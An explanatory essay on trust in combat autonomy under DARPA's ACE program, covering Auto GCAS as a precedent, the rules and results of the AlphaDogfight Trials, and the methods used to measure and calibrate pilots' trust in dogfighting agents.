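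Even then, about two thirds of the pilots had never experienced an activation. Most of them must have based their trust on videos, other pilots' stories, training and practice recoveries. The study can't show how much each of these contributed, since they all increased together. Survey responses also fell by almost half, and if skeptical pilots were more likely to stop answering, the rise in trust would look larger than it was.

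High trust is desirable only if it matches the system's reliability, and the chevrons raise doubt about whether it does. Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots might use them to judge how close to the ground they could fly, and so take greater risks. Ho and colleagues found in the first year that the chevrons could change how pilots flew. Lyons reported that by the third year pilots were using them when strafing, both in training and in operations. This may have made strafing safer by giving pilots a better sense of when to pull up, but it may also have encouraged them to dive lower, leaving less margin if the system failed.

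### Is it a precedent for an AI dogfighter?

Dan Javorsek, ACE's first program manager, treated Auto GCAS as a step toward AI pilots. His *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022) placed it on a chart of increasing autonomy that ran from the 1912 autopilot to ACE. He argued that carmakers had built trust by adding small features such as cruise control and lane keeping while a person stayed in charge, and that Auto GCAS was the same kind of feature. He contrasted this with the Air Force's plan to jump to full autonomy using very few flight hours on one aircraft, VISTA, with two L-39s to follow, so his account of Auto GCAS was partly a criticism of how the Air Force was testing AI pilots.

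The trust studies found that pilots who had resisted giving up control to Auto GCAS accepted it within a few years, largely because they had seen it work. Pilots flying with a dogfighting agent would also have to accept maneuvers they did not command. Pilots came to trust Auto GCAS without having been rescued by it themselves, so they might not need to fly with an agent for long before trusting it either.

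Auto GCAS requires much less trust from pilots than a dogfighting agent does. Most pilots in the study had never felt it take over, whereas an agent in a dogfight controls the aircraft continuously. When Auto GCAS acts correctly, the pilot is about to die, so almost any recovery is an improvement. A dogfighting agent takes over from a trained pilot who could have flown the fight, so it has to be good enough to justify handing over control.

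The collision system's decisions are also easier to check than a dogfighting agent's. Its rules are fixed, and after an activation, investigators can use the recorded flight path to work out whether the aircraft would have hit the ground. In a dogfight, the opponent adapts, and there is seldom a single correct turn at a given moment. An agent may also win with a poor maneuver because its opponent made a worse one.

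A learned agent's errors are also harder to explain, and Javorsek called the verification of deep reinforcement learning "unbounded". F-16 pilots forgave early faults partly because someone could tell them what had failed and when it would be fixed, which an agent's developers may be unable to do.

Auto GCAS is a closer precedent for the safety software around an AI agent than for the agent itself. Singletary and colleagues describe it as a form of run-time assurance that supervises a complex controller, a role filled by the human pilot. An AI agent could take the pilot's place without changing that role much.

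Pilots changed their minds about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System after real rescues, which were the strongest evidence for trusting it. A dogfighting agent can't build a similar record in peacetime. Its developers can offer only practice fights, and pilots have to judge how closely those resemble combat.

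## The AlphaDogfight Trials, 2019 to 2020

DARPA held its first practice fights, the AlphaDogfight Trials, from September 2019 to August 2020. Eight teams trained agents to fly a simulated F-16 in one-against-one gun fights. The winner was Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, whose agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five fights. Much of that score was due to the contest's rules, which made the quickest way to win a head-on gun attack that fighter pilots aren't allowed to practice.

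### The teams and their practice opponents

According to DeMay and colleagues, the organizers wanted to know whether an AI algorithm could learn close-range air combat at all, whether a contest would attract companies outside the usual defense contractors, and whether it would speed up development. DARPA chose Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. One of the eight was a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). There was no prize money. As Pressman (2020) reported in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*, Heron won an old flight helmet that had belonged to Dan Javorsek, the ACE program manager.

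Johns Hopkins APL gave the teams a range of opponents to train against. "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. "Rosie" made small changes in altitude and speed on a timer. "BUD FSM" represented a novice pilot and used a scripted response for each stage of a fight. "AlphaMav0" represented an expert and had learned by fighting copies of itself, without human examples.

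In the first trial in November 2019, the teams' agents fought only the laboratory's opponents. The War Zone's *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020) says the agents flew a simulated F-15 and switched to the F-16 for the second trial in January. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, the agents struggled just to fly the aircraft in November, but by January Javorsek's pilots thought the agents' maneuvers looked a lot like basic fighter maneuvers.

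The pandemic delayed the final from April to August, and APL used the gap to add an online scrimmage in May between the teams' agents. The delay may have affected how convincingly Heron won. Brett Darcey, the company's vice president, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that Heron had been well ahead in April but other teams then caught up. He said he didn't know whether Heron would have won in June or July.

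### The rules of a fight

Both aircraft used the same F-16 model in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator. The model could move along and rotate about all three axes, and it took the same inputs as a real F-16's flight control system.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat*, describe the rest of the rules. An agent could send 50 control inputs per simulated second, and its data on both aircraft contained no sensor noise. To do damage, it had to hold the opponent inside the weapons engagement zone, a 2-degree cone from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of its nose. Each aircraft began with a health of 1 and lost (3000 − d)/2500 per second while it was in the other's cone at a distance of d feet. An aircraft lost the fight if its health reached zero or if it dropped below the hard deck, a minimum altitude of 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after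 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

| Distance (feet) | Damage per second | Time to destroy an undamaged aircraft (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 5.0 |

An aircraft did damage just by pointing at its opponent, with no trigger to pull, so Pressman called the weapon essentially a laser beam. Ben Bell, the lead developer of Heron's agent, told Aviation Week that this meant the teams didn't have to train an agent when to fire, for which there is very little data.

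### How the scoring rewarded head-on attacks

When two aircraft fly straight at each other, the distance between them shrinks at their closing speed v, which is the sum of their speeds. If one of them aims perfectly all the way through the zone, the total damage is

D = (1/v) × ∫ (3000 − r)/2500 dr = 1250/v,

where the integral runs from r = 500 to r = 3,000 feet and v is in feet per second. An undamaged opponent has a health of 1, so a single pass can destroy it if the closing speed is no more than 1,250 feet per second, or about 370 knots for each aircraft. The pass takes two seconds.

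Faster passes do only slightly less damage. If both aircraft fly at 500 miles per hour, the closing speed is about 1,470 feet per second and a perfect pass takes away 0.85 of the opponent's health. After that, less than a fifth of a second of accurate aim at 1,000 feet would end the fight.

A shot from behind does as much damage per second, and the opponent can't shoot back. But to get it, an agent has to outmaneuver an identical aircraft, and five minutes may not be long enough. A head-on shot is available within seconds of a neutral start, but the opponent can take it too. If both aim perfectly, both are shot down at the same moment, so the winner is the one that keeps its nose on the target for more of those two seconds. The cone extended only one degree to either side of the nose. Holding an aim that precise while closing at such speed is hard for a person and much easier for software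 with exact data.

Half of the damage in a perfect pass came in the last 730 feet, so an agent that turned away early to avoid a collision gave up much of the damage it could have done. Flying close carried no penalty in itself, because an aircraft could lose only through gun damage or by going below the hard deck.

The simulator also came with a ready-made reward for training. It was the opponent's accumulated damage averaged over the full 300 seconds, or zero if the agent had lost all its own health. A sudden kill after 10 seconds scored about 0.97 and the same kill after 150 seconds only 0.5, so an agent trained on this reward would learn to win quickly. Teams could also write their own rewards.

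### Self-play

AlphaMav0 trained by self-play, in which an agent fights earlier versions of itself. An agent learns little from opponents that are much stronger than it is, or much weaker, as Zombie is for a good agent. Self-play provides opponents of about the right strength at every stage, without anyone having to program them.

APL's training framework, the Coliseum, kept a pool of frozen past versions of an agent. The current version fought them until it won a large enough share of its fights. The Coliseum then froze a copy, added it to the pool and continued training. It estimated each version's skill with Elo ratings, the system chess players use, and chose stronger opponents more often. It still included some weaker ones because an agent that fights only its latest copy may specialize in beating that copy. For example, it might learn a turn that works against a skilled opponent and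 then lose to a clumsy one that doesn't react as expected.

The result of a fight comes only at the end and gives the agent little information about which of its thousands of control inputs mattered. Developers can add extra rewards for "good" behavior, a method called reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues objected that this builds in part of the solution and so limits what the agent can discover. They preferred a curriculum, in which agents started with easier scenarios. Each time an agent won often enough, the Coliseum moved the scenario one step closer to the full dogfight.

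### Lockheed Martin's two-level agent

Lockheed Martin relied heavily on shaped rewards. Its agent, PHANG-MAN, had three specialist policies and a selector that chose which one flew the aircraft. The specialists received the same information but trained from different starting situations and with different rewards.

- **Control Zone** tried to get behind the opponent and stay there. Its developers drew on the knowledge of retired fighter pilots to design its reward, which paid it for closing in during a chase and penalized it for flying too low or overshooting.
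- **Aggressive Shooter** earned more for shots at close range, as in the contest's damage formula. It learned to attack from the front and the side, which often left it open to a counterattack.
- **Conservative Shooter** earned the same for a shot at any distance in the zone. It learned to hold a firing position even when the damage was low, and it tried as hard to avoid distant shots as near ones.

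The selector chose a specialist 10 times a second, and that specialist sent commands 50 times a second. Pope and colleagues trained the specialists first and then froze them, so the selector didn't have to learn to use policies that were still changing. The selector's reward was close to the contest's damage formula, with a bonus for pointing at the opponent.

All four networks learned through soft actor-critic, a method in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. The actor tries to maximize the expected sum of

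r + αH,

where r is the reward at each step, H (the entropy) measures how varied the policy's choices are, and α sets how much that variety is worth. The second term keeps the agent trying alternatives when it might otherwise settle on the first maneuver that works.

Against any single opponent, the selector did at least as well as the best specialist, and across several opponents it did much better than any specialist. It also adapted to its opponent, using the specialists in different proportions against a copy of itself than against an agent that moved at random. The developers tested successive versions against the same three opponents, and the combined wins minus losses rose from 52 for the first version to 134 for the best.

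The developers' decision to give the aircraft ten times their normal health during training probably backfired. Even a perfect head-on pass at 1,250 feet per second would take away only a tenth of that health. Fights were therefore long enough that it made sense to give up some damage early for a better position later, but in the contest, a fight could end on the first pass. The developers also hadn't rewarded PHANG-MAN for finishing off a badly damaged opponent, and they suspect that this taught it to give away near victories.

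### Heron Systems' agent

Heron published much less about its agent, Falco, and most of what is known comes from interviews. The company also began with soft actor-critic, but its agents stopped improving. In February or March 2020 it switched to proximal policy optimization, which limits how far the policy can change in each round of training.

The reward, which Darcey described as simple, depended mainly on the distance to the target and the angle between Falco's nose and the target. Falco trained in a league similar to the one used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the video game StarCraft II. According to Bell, the league contained 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Falco therefore faced more varied opponents than if it had fought only copies of itself, and Bell believed this variety was why it could beat any opponent it met.

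The published figures for Falco's training don't agree. Darcey put the total at 31 years of flight time and thought each training step was a tenth of a second. At that length, the four billion steps Heron mentioned would come to about 13 years, though Aviation Week gives four billion as a minimum. Aviation Week also reports that Falco trained through "billions of dogfights", which can't be right if the total was 31 years. If fights lasted a minute on average, there would have been about 16 million, still far more than any pilot will ever fly.

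Heron didn't instruct Falco to attack head-on. Darcey said the company's best guess was that the agents in the league became so good at ordinary maneuvering that many of their fights ended in draws. Some then began to win more often by shooting during the first pass, and the tactic spread because Heron kept the winners. The tactic made sense under the contest's scoring, and it shows how an agent can learn something that the rules reward but its developers didn't plan.

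Falco also aimed well partly because it changed its commands only about 10 times a second, although the simulator allowed 50. Bell told Aviation Today that this made its flying smoother. An agent that can't correct its aim constantly has to line up on a path that will keep the opponent in the cone for the next few seconds.

### The tournament

On the first day of the final, the eight agents fought opponents provided by the laboratory. On the second day, every agent fought each of the others 20 times, from starts that ranged from offensive to defensive. The best four advanced to the third day, when every fight had a neutral start.

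| Match | Fights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Semifinal: Lockheed Martin against PhysicsAI | 20 | 13–2 |
| Semifinal: Heron Systems against Aurora | 20 | 17–2 |
| Final: Heron Systems against Lockheed Martin | 20 | 16–4 |
| Heron Systems against "Banger" | 5 | 5–0 |
| Lockheed Martin against a weapons school graduate | 5 | 5–0 |

The scores count kills, so the missing fights in the semifinals presumably had no winner. Against other software, Falco recorded 213 kills and 16 deaths, according to the Center for Public Integrity, which also reported that one of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day. In the simulator, each crash lost the agent one fight. Falco had become safer by the final. Bell said that in earlier trials Heron's agents went below the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations, and the company had worked to eliminate this before the final.

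Heron beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final, but the fights were closer than that score suggests. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's PHANG-MAN scored 7 percent more shots than Heron's Falco, but from farther away. PHANG-MAN broke off its attacks at about 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, while Falco kept closing. Under the damage formula, an attacker that stops at 800 feet gives up about 23 percent of the damage a perfect pass can inflict. At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, it would take 77 percent of its opponent's health and lose all of its own. The real fights were messier, but most ended in a similar way, with PHANG-MAN destroyed in the first exchange and Falco barely surviving.

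When PHANG-MAN survived that exchange, it usually got into a commanding position, so it may have been the better agent at the kind of maneuvering pilots train for. If the gun had been weaker or the rules had banned frontal shots, PHANG-MAN could have won the final.

### Five fights against Banger

The pilot who faced Falco used only his call sign, "Banger". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes him as a member of the District of Columbia Air National Guard with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. He had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, which trains expert pilots to teach others. He sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. His display showed Falco's distance, as well as its direction when it was out of view, and his whole field of vision flashed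 red when he took damage.

All five fights started neutral, at different altitudes. Falco won the first four quickly, mostly with shots at the merge. Banger tried to dodge as Falco came at him, but it twisted around behind him. Between rounds, he said that the standard things fighter pilots do weren't working.

Banger lasted longer each time. In the fifth fight he turned hard out of Falco's plane of attack, survived the early passes and took the fight down toward the hard deck, where Heron's agents had once been prone to crash. Falco didn't crash, and it shot him down after a long turning fight at 9 g. The whole match took about ten minutes, and Banger never got a shot on target.

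The fifth fight is the best evidence that Falco could do more than win a head-on shooting match, though one long fight against a human is limited evidence. Darcey said that in this fight, and in some against Lockheed Martin, the opponent avoided a head-on exchange and Falco used conventional maneuvering to get behind it.

### How much a 5–0 score proves

If the five fights were independent and Falco had the same probability p of winning each, it would win all five with probability p⁵, which is below 5 percent when p is below about 0.55. At 95 percent confidence, the 5–0 score therefore supports only a win rate above about 55 percent in such fights. Supporting a rate above 90 percent would have required 29 straight wins. By the same method, Falco's 16–4 record against PHANG-MAN supports a slightly higher minimum of about 60 percent, despite the four losses, because it covers 20 fights.

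The fights weren't really independent, since the same pilot flew all of them and was learning as he went, and they can't show how other pilots would have done. The course of the fights is stronger evidence than the score. A Navy F/A-18 squadron commander, writing in The War Zone, counted 15 valid gun shots by the agent and none by Banger, who would probably have had at least one if he had been close to winning.

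Lockheed Martin's result makes it less likely that Heron won by luck. PHANG-MAN also won 5–0, against a graduate of the same instructor course, and Pope and colleagues describe it as one of four agents that beat the human. But the result is also a reason for caution about the setup, because PHANG-MAN had lost 16–4 to Falco and still did just as well against a person. Either both agents were far better than an expert pilot or the conditions gave any competent agent a large advantage. A rematch without frontal shots, or with noisy data for the agents, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

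### Advantages on each side

Perfect information was probably the agents' largest advantage. Falco knew exactly where Banger's aircraft was, how fast it was moving and how it was turning, even when it was behind. A pilot has to judge all this by eye. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, said in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that perceiving what the opponent is doing is the hardest part of a dogfight, and that pilots watch for tiny changes that signal its next move. Bell acknowledged that the headset made this harder. The aids on Banger's display made up for some of the difficulty, but he still had to read them and work the controls by hand.

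Banger's training also put him at a disadvantage. Air Force rules don't allow pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other in practice, or to shoot from more than 135 degrees off the opponent's tail, where 180 degrees is head-on. Falco had not learned to keep to these limits, and sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Javorsek said both aircraft routinely broke them, so Banger did adapt. But he had spent years learning to avoid the position in which Falco was strongest.

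These rules exist to prevent accidents in training and would not apply in a war, so a tactic that breaks them can still be realistic. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such a shot at an enemy. However, some of the risks behind the rules also exist in combat. For example, a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

The simulated gun is a more serious problem. According to the Navy commander, a pilot in a real head-on pass has about three seconds to work out the range, the opponent's plane of motion and how far ahead to aim, while also trying to avoid a collision. He considered it a low-probability shot even for someone who had practiced it. In the simulator, the target took damage from the moment it entered the cone until it left, which made the head-on shot the most efficient way to win the contest.

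Some conditions favored Banger. He could change his tactics between fights, whereas the rules didn't allow agents to learn during the event, and he had watched Falco's earlier matches. He also didn't feel the g-forces. The Navy commander recalled holding 9 g in a centrifuge for about 30 seconds and then going home to nap. In a real aircraft, Banger might not have sustained the turns that made his fifth fight last so long. The commander was impressed by how efficiently Falco used its speed and altitude, and he expected that an AI could shoot a missile faster than he could if it had the same data.

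### An agent that takes even odds

Even if Falco could do all this in a real aircraft, its tactics might make it a poor wingman. Bell said it gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and protecting itself, so it would accept a 51 percent chance of a kill going into a neutral merge. This is correct in a game where a win and a loss count the same. But if the other 49 percent were losses, an aircraft that accepted five such fights would have about a 3 percent chance of surviving them all. An air force might accept that risk for a cheap drone, but not for an aircraft with a pilot on board.

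Bell said Heron could adjust Falco to put more weight on its own safety. It might then have given up some of the frontal attacks that won the contest, so we can't judge from the 5–0 score how well a more careful version would do. Falco also couldn't accept instructions from a person. Darcey expected trouble if it had to fight alongside a human, because it would rely on its partner to make the same head-on passes, which no human would do.

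### What DARPA wanted from the match

The organizers mostly accepted these criticisms but said the match had a different purpose. Javorsek told Pressman that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers", and that pilots never trust simulation alone. In DARPA's announcement, he said his goal was to earn a fighter pilot's respect by showing that an agent could quickly learn basic fighter maneuvers and use them in a simulated dogfight. He said he would consider the event a success if it convinced even a couple of pilots. Darcey agreed that Falco had a great advantage over the human, but said the point was to show that people should take the technology seriously.

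This fairly answers anyone who took the match as a test of who would win a war. But the trials showed that agents could go from barely flying to controlling a detailed F-16 model with great precision in less than a year, and that a small company could beat Lockheed Martin at it. As for pilots' respect, Banger said he would lack integrity if he claimed not to trust the AI's fine motor control, and he had good grounds for this narrow trust.

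But the organizers sometimes made stronger claims. David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director, said in his opening speech that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. DeMay and colleagues wrote that the agents had surpassed human experts, though they acknowledged in the same article that perfect information was unrealistic. Javorsek was more cautious, estimating that even a finished system would take about 10 years to reach a fighter such as the F-16. Gen. James Holmes, the head of Air Combat Command, told Aviation Today that he would like to try such agents first as practice opponents for crewed aircraft.

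Heron next planned to test Falco on a real aircraft. Darcey intended to use small drones with wingspans of two or three feet, and he wanted them to be cheap because he expected to crash them. He would still give Falco the opponent's exact position, so that the first flights would test only whether it could control a real aircraft as it had the simulated one.

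## Measuring pilots' trust in the ACE program

While the companies prepared their agents for real aircraft, other ACE contractors studied the pilots who would fly with them. DARPA wanted ways to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust" in combat autonomy. In the experiments, a pilot did a battle-management task while an agent, or what seemed to be one, flew the aircraft in a dogfight. A pilot who didn't trust the agent would keep checking the dogfight or take the controls instead of concentrating on the task.

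SoarTech, one of the eight AlphaDogfight teams, won the contract for this work and named it ACE-TRUST. It led the first phase with support from Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021).

### The flights in Iowa

Engineering professor Tom Schnell and his team at the Iowa laboratory he directs wanted to know whether pilots would trust the AI or take over from it, according to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*. In the laboratory's instrumented L-29, a safety pilot sat in front, and the subject, or evaluation pilot, sat in the back and played a mission commander.

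Glenn Taylor of SoarTech used a standard definition of trust that includes vulnerability: the person expects the agent to help and has something to lose if it doesn't. Testing in a simulator would have been cheaper, but a pilot who relies on a bad agent there risks only losing a game. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) lists physiological measures of trust such as heart rate, skin conductance and eye tracking, and behavioral measures such as attending to other tasks and taking over control.

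Javorsek described two of these measures in Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*. The first compared the time a pilot spent looking out of the window to check on the agent with the time spent on the battle-management task. The researchers measured this by tracking the direction of the pilot's head and eyes. The second was time per disengagement, or how long the agent stayed in control before the pilot took over. Javorsek called it a major metric for the program.

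The physiological data are the hardest to interpret. A pilot's heart rate rises in a hard turn whether the pilot or the AI is flying, and skin conductance increases with sweating, which can come from heat or effort as well as fear.

### Who flew the aircraft

In the L-29 flights that ACE publicized in 2021, a human pilot handled the controls, and accounts differ on how much an AI contributed. Aerospace Testing International reported that the safety pilot carried out control inputs generated by an AI, so it appeared to the evaluation pilot that the AI was flying. The War Zone gave much the same account. Johns Hopkins APL, which advised ACE on measuring trust, wrote of "another pilot acting as the AI", which could mean that the pilot followed an AI's commands or only imitated one. None of the three made clear whether the evaluation pilots believed an AI was flying or had agreed to imagine it.

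Later descriptions from the same laboratory don't fully settle whether an AI was flying the aircraft in the trust experiments. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, wrote that their pilots monitored an autonomous agent controlling the aircraft. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, wrote of agents that were "simulated to be in control" during live combat maneuvers. Mackenzie (2024), in *AI-Powered Flight Tests for Air-to-Air Missions*, reported that an AI eventually flew one of the laboratory's L-29s directly, but those flights were intercept tests for Lockheed Martin.

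Psychologists call this setup a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which a hidden person does the work of a machine that doesn't exist yet or isn't safe enough to use. It let ACE study pilots in real flight almost two years before its agents first flew the X-62A. It also gives the researchers control, since the hidden person can repeat a maneuver or make a mistake on request.

However, the evaluation pilots were reacting to an unusually well-behaved AI, because a safety pilot would presumably refuse a command that was about to cause a collision and smooth out abrupt ones. A human standing in for an agent would also avoid Falco's strangest habit, passing within 100 feet of its opponent. Evaluation pilots who knew that a colleague was holding the stick had a good reason to relax that was unrelated to AI. The flights can show whether the instruments work, but they are weak evidence of how much pilots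 would trust a learned agent.

### Published results

Highland and colleagues ran the most informative published experiment, with funding from the Air Force Test Pilot School. Nine evaluation pilots took part in nine short combat scenarios in live flight. They worked as mission managers while monitoring the agent, and the researchers recorded their eye movements, mental workload, task performance and disengagements.

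Highland and colleagues reported that they could measure potential indicators of trust during flight, whereas most earlier studies had relied on questionnaires analyzed afterwards. The indicators were disengagements, workload and a cross-check ratio, which reflects how much the pilot checks on the agent. The team validated them against pilots' ratings of their own trust, the traditional measure.

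Agreement with the pilots' own ratings suggests that the indicators track trust, but Highland and colleagues left it to future work to distinguish appropriate trust from overtrust and undertrust. The sample was also only nine pilots. At that size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so a comparison between pilots could detect only a strong relationship. Repeated vignettes help with comparisons within one pilot.

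Smith and Schnell tried to change pilots' attention as well as measure it. Their participants did non-flying tasks related to the fight, with and without a new "attention calibration system". With the system, task performance and trust went up and workload went down. This result is useful for cockpit design, but the experiment only simulated the agent's control, so it is hard to say how much trust the agent deserved and whether the increase made participants' trust better calibrated.

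The program also held a "Trust Capstone" in January 2023, where the Test Pilot School used simulators to measure what DARPA called pilot-agent alignment. DARPA planned to follow it with trust-calibration flights in the X-62A later that year. No results from the capstone or from such flights appear to be public.

### Why looking away is ambiguous

The time a pilot spends on the battle-management task is only indirect evidence of trust. The task may be so demanding that the pilot has no attention left for the dogfight. Or the pilot may be complacent after a long run of uneventful fights and check the agent less often than its record justifies.

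Looking outside is also an ambiguous measure of trust. Fighter pilots learn to keep the opponent in sight and may do it out of habit, or because the dogfight interests them more than the tablet. Looking also takes effort when the opponent is behind, because the pilot has to twist around, and in a 5 g turn a head and helmet that together weigh 15 pounds feel like 75. Pilots might therefore check on the agent least in defensive fights, even though those fights worry them most.

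*An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) examines how pilot workload changes during air combat maneuvers flown by an autonomous pilot. It considers features of the fight, such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions, and features of the cockpit, such as the number of tasks and the information on display. If workload jumps whenever the opponent gets close, researchers can account for that before they interpret a change in gaze as a change in trust.

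Workload can't distinguish justified trust from complacency, though. One would expect roughly the following from a pilot who seldom looks at the fight:

| Reason for looking away | Workload | Performance on the task | Response to a serious error by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | Moderate | Good | Takes over in time |
| Overload | High | Often poor | Misses it or reacts late |
| Complacency | Low or moderate | Good | Misses it or reacts late |

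As long as the agent flies well, a complacent pilot and one with justified trust may produce the same data.

### Calibrated trust

Taylor described two kinds of mistake that calibrating trust should minimize. Misuse is deferring to the autonomy when one shouldn't, and disuse is failing to use it when one should. To detect them, he borrowed a scheme from Okamura and Yamada (2020), which compares three probabilities:

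- P_auto is the probability that the agent will succeed at the task.
- P_man is the probability that the person would succeed at it manually.
- P_trust is the person's estimate of P_auto.

A person over-trusts the agent if P_trust > P_man > P_auto, and under-trusts it if P_trust < P_man < P_auto. Suppose a pilot would win a certain type of fight 70 percent of the time (P_man) and believes the agent would win 80 percent (P_trust). If the agent really wins 60 percent (P_auto), the pilot is wrong to leave it in control. If it wins 95 percent, the pilot has underestimated it but is still right to leave it in control, so this isn't a fault under the scheme. The scheme only requires the person to rely on the agent in the right cases, not to estimate its ability accurately.

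The probabilities also depend on the situation. For example, an agent might win 90 percent of its fights from an offensive start and 30 percent from a defensive one, while the pilot would win 55 percent of either. A pilot who knows only that the agent wins 60 percent overall will always leave it in control, and so will over-trust it in defensive fights.

This makes P_auto difficult to establish for a dogfighting agent. The agent has to fly many times from each kind of starting condition, against opponents of realistic skill, and pilots then have to fly the same fights for comparison. "Success" also needs a definition. A pilot could reasonably trust an agent like Falco to hit its opponent but not to keep a safe distance, so a single trust score would combine two judgments that should be separate.

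A good measure therefore has to compare the pilot's reliance with the agent's actual reliability and include cases in which the agent fails. Researchers have to insert faults deliberately, because waiting for failures to happen by themselves would take too long. If all nine of Highland's pilots flew all nine vignettes, that made 81 runs, and an agent that failed in 1 percent of runs would have had a 44 percent chance of completing them all without a failure. The inserted faults also have to be fairly rare, because a pilot who sees the agent fail every few minutes will watch it more closely than a pilot in service would.

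Researchers have used this approach with fighter pilots and simulated drones. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which 13 active and retired pilots flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator. A drone made errors in four of the scenarios, and none did in the other two. Because the researchers knew which drones were reliable, they could tell whether a pilot was right to distrust one. Inserting faults is much easier in a simulator, where a pilot who misses one isn't harmed.

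By the end of its first phase, ACE had not yet assessed pilots' trust against the capabilities of the autonomy. Halldale reported in November 2021 that SoarTech had measured and modeled that trust, and that this assessment was the next step. The Air Force also surveyed pilots about their trust in a ground collision avoidance system, but those researchers could at least point to crashes the system had prevented.

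### Displays that tell pilots how much to trust the agent

SoarTech also wanted to correct miscalibrated trust during the flight. It planned to estimate the pilot's trust and the agent's trustworthiness continuously, and to change the cockpit display when the two didn't match. Taylor cited supporting research by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), which found that people calibrated their trust better when a system kept them informed of its current confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability.

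The company built a prototype in virtual reality with three cues on a head-mounted display. The first showed whether the agent rated its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, and which way the fight was going. The second gave the estimated chance of winning within the next 30 seconds as a number, based on a third-party assessment of how the agent had done in similar situations. The third warned of the direction and strength of the next turn, and a voice alert sounded if the predicted g-force passed a threshold.

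Pilots found the first indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. The win estimate, which comes closest to P_auto, was difficult to compute, and Taylor noted that it has to be reliable to be useful. The turn warning wasn't fully working when the pilots evaluated it. The agents reassessed the fight several times a second, so the display had to slow the information to a rate people could follow.

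These are partly engineering problems, but the win estimate raises a harder one because a wrong estimate will miscalibrate the pilot's trust while appearing to correct it. An agent's developers would also have to accept a display that is sometimes meant to lower pilots' trust in their product. Taylor called this counterintuitive but necessary.

### Hours per disengagement

In his September 2022 briefing, "Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith", Javorsek proposed that the Air Force count hours per disengagement for combat aircraft, modeled on the self-driving car companies' main metric, miles per disengagement. By then he was directing US operational testing of the F-35.

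He argued that carmakers had to make their vehicles capable and get people to trust them, and that having a person ready to take over helped with both. That person made it safe enough to test on public roads, so the companies could collect a large volume of data. As the system improved, people could see takeovers become rarer. He said that every self-driving vehicle under test in California had such a person.

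Javorsek then compared the amount of testing done by self-driving car companies and the Air Force. Waymo, one of 36 companies testing in California, had driven 20 million miles on public roads by January 2020, and tens of billions in simulation. He said it would take 275 million miles to prove that a self-driving vehicle is at least as trustworthy as a human. He asked how many hours the Air Force had, and listed its current test aircraft as "1? 2?".

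The figure of 275 million comes from a simple calculation. If fatal crashes occur at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). For 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below λ, this chance must be no more than 0.05, which gives

m ≈ 3/λ.

American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe.

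The same formula shows how serious the Air Force's shortage was. If crewed fighters crash once in 50,000 flying hours, an agent would have to fly about 150,000 hours without a crash to match that record. This would take one aircraft 600 years at 250 hours a year, and a squadron of 24 would need 25 years at that rate.

Javorsek proposed converting all crewed aircraft into test assets for autonomy, so that full squadrons could fly thousands of hours with a pilot ready to take over. He left the number of years unspecified. By the calculation above, even thousands of hours wouldn't prove that an agent crashes as rarely as a person, but they would produce many disengagements to learn from, which is a good argument for a metric based on an event more common than crashes.

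Hours per disengagement is a flawed measure because it depends on the pilot as well as the agent. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in 10 of 100 fights. One pilot takes over in nine of those ten fights and in one other where there was no need. Another takes over in only one of the ten and in nine others needlessly. Both pilots have ten disengagements and so the same score, although the first pilot's trust is well calibrated and the second's is badly wrong. A complacent pilot who never took over would make the agent look perfect.

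Javorsek's slides included the remark that what is measured is managed. If the Air Force judged agents by this metric, a safety pilot might be tempted to wait longer before disengaging, which would improve the score but make the flight more dangerous. The metric would be more useful if testers recorded the reason for each takeover and searched the flight data for errors the pilot let pass. Javorsek also noted a finding from RAND, a research institute, that miles alone are not enough to build trust, which also requires the operator's engagement.

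In *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, Javorsek (2021) presented ACE's planned small drones and L-39s as steps in building trust. Without them, pilots had fewer intermediate stages in which to get used to the agents.

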